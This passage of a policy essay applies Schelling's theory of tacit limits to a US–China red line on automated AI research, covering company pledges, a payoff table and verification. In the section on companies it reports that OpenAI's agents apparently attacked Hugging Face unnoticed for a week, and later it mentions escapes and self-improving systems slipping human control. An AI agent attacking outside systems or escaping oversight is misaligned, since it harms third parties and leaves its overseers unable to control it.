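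One exchange came closer to what Schelling described. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The commitment was specific enough for a competitor to copy. But both companies are American, and the commitment would not reassure Washington unless a Chinese laboratory made it too.

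Written promises have fared worse. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its safety policy and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A competitor could reasonably conclude that a company will keep a published limit only until the limit puts it at a disadvantage.

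The old pledge was always a weak line because it bound one company whatever the others did. Schelling expected restraint to last where each side holds back on condition that the other does. Under Anthropic's revision, the company will pause only when it is well ahead, which offers its competitors nothing in return for pausing too. Anthropic has acted somewhat better than its written policy, since it did suspend some training that summer.

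### Too many candidates

Each new proposal gives governments another line to consider. By late 2026 they could choose among the scientists' five lines, the campaigners' ten examples, several computing thresholds and each large company's internal limits. As in Schelling's tax puzzle, enough alternatives can make the obvious answer hard to see, and a government that wants no line can exploit this by welcoming every proposal.

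The campaigners reply that the proposals are converging. They held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up each time, including loss of control and cyberattacks. But governments could agree on these areas, and even that loss of control is unacceptable, without agreeing on what a laboratory must stop doing.

A better reply comes from the pie experiment, in which extra white slices made the one red slice easier to pick. Having many alternatives does little harm if one is plainly different. The idea that a person must decide has appeared in the Beijing statement, the nuclear affirmation and both governments' accounts of Shenzhen, and no computing threshold has been repeated as much at that level. This favours the approval rule over the other candidates, though it is weak against a state that deliberately seeks dominance.

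### Where the leader and the follower would draw it

Suppose one state is ahead in AI and the other threatens to act against it. As in the earlier worked example, the follower loses 0.5 for each point the leader advances and another 10 if it responds. The leader gains 0.3 per point and loses 30 if the follower responds, which matches the earlier figures. Without a shared line, suppose the follower responds at 60 half the time, and the leader otherwise goes on to 100. If the follower responds, the leader loses 12 and the follower loses 40. If it doesn't, the leader gains 30 and the follower loses 50.

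| Outcome | Leader's gain | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No shared line (average) | 9 | 45 |
| Both keep to a line at 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Both keep to a line at 50 | 15 | 25 |
| Both keep to a line at 75 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

The leader and the follower both do better with any line above 30 and below 80 than with no line. At 80 or above, the follower would no longer have a reason to respond. Within that range, the leader wants the line as high as possible, while the follower wants it as low as possible. In the disc experiment, cues helped less as the players' stakes diverged.

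The leader also gains from delay. Once it has reached 50, a line at 30 would require it to undo what it has done, so the lower part of the range is no longer available. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports, and the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit.

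Schelling's 1960 essay has a good answer to this objection. He conceded that a complete ban on tests would favour one side somewhat, but thought part of its appeal might be that the bias was dictated by circumstances "rather than by either side to the other". A government can accept an unfavourable line more easily if its rival did not design it. On this view arbitrariness is an advantage, because a limit adjusted to the current balance would look like one side's demand. He also thought that combining several measures would let their biases cancel out, so the follower might accept a late line on research if it came with looser limits on chips. The leader would dislike that trade, since more chips would help the follower catch up.

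The leader could instead make the follower less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. Penalties that seem large today may mean little to a country that AI has made far stronger, and a government's intentions may change once dominance is within reach. The same difficulties apply to a promise to stop at a red line.

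They reply that rivals are uncertain whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would abuse it. With that much doubt, partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. However, if reassurance cut the follower's loss from 0.5 to 0.3 per point, the follower could tolerate a later red line but would no longer have a reason to enforce one above about 67.

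### Companies would cross first

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies are building the leading AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists this among the reasons arms control for AI will be difficult. Companies competing to be first may give too little weight to national interests, and the technology can change during negotiations. A president who promised that no American laboratory would cross a line would be promising on behalf of firms that do not always know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

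A rival may not distinguish between a private lab and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private lab, as an extension of American state power. If China would hold the US government responsible when an American company crossed the line, the US government has a reason to prevent it. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member government to make its own chemical companies comply.

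Law can make a line a shared expectation only after a government decides to use it, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. If a company expects no penalty at home, only a foreign government's threat could deter it, and the company may understand that threat less well than its own government does.

### Neither government has named the line

No public statement from Washington or Beijing seems to treat the automation of AI research as a trigger for action against a rival. Bessent's descriptions of the dialogue cover testing, warnings and human judgement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation and anything that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. China has come slightly closer. MIRI quotes TC260, the country's main AI standards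 body, as warning that self-improving systems might escape human control, which "demands attention and vigilance". The warning comes from a technical committee and sets no limit.

A tacit limit can exist even if governments stay silent about it or deny it. Schelling thought in 1960 that both superpowers would probably keep a limited war non-nuclear, though both often denounced the idea in public. He suspected that an enemy's restraint might be more convincing when it visibly served the enemy's own interest than when it rested on a signed agreement. He admitted that such limits were "uncertain and insecure", because nobody had even nominally promised to honour them.

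Restraint is harder to observe in AI research than it was with nuclear weapons. Each superpower could usually tell whether the other was testing, and everyone could tell whether a war had gone nuclear. But Beijing could not see whether an American laboratory had handed its research over to AI systems or declined to. Tacit restraint cannot spread from one country to another unless someone makes it visible, so evaluators inside laboratories may matter more than declarations.

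A crisis might lead governments to agree sooner. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid global agreement may become politically possible only once the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. But the crisis would also influence which line seemed obvious. After the attack on Hugging Face, companies and governments focused on escapes and alerts. If the next emergency involves a cyberattack or a weapon, governments will probably draw a line against that danger, and a line for automated research will remain one proposal among many.

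The test moratorium that Schelling described lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.
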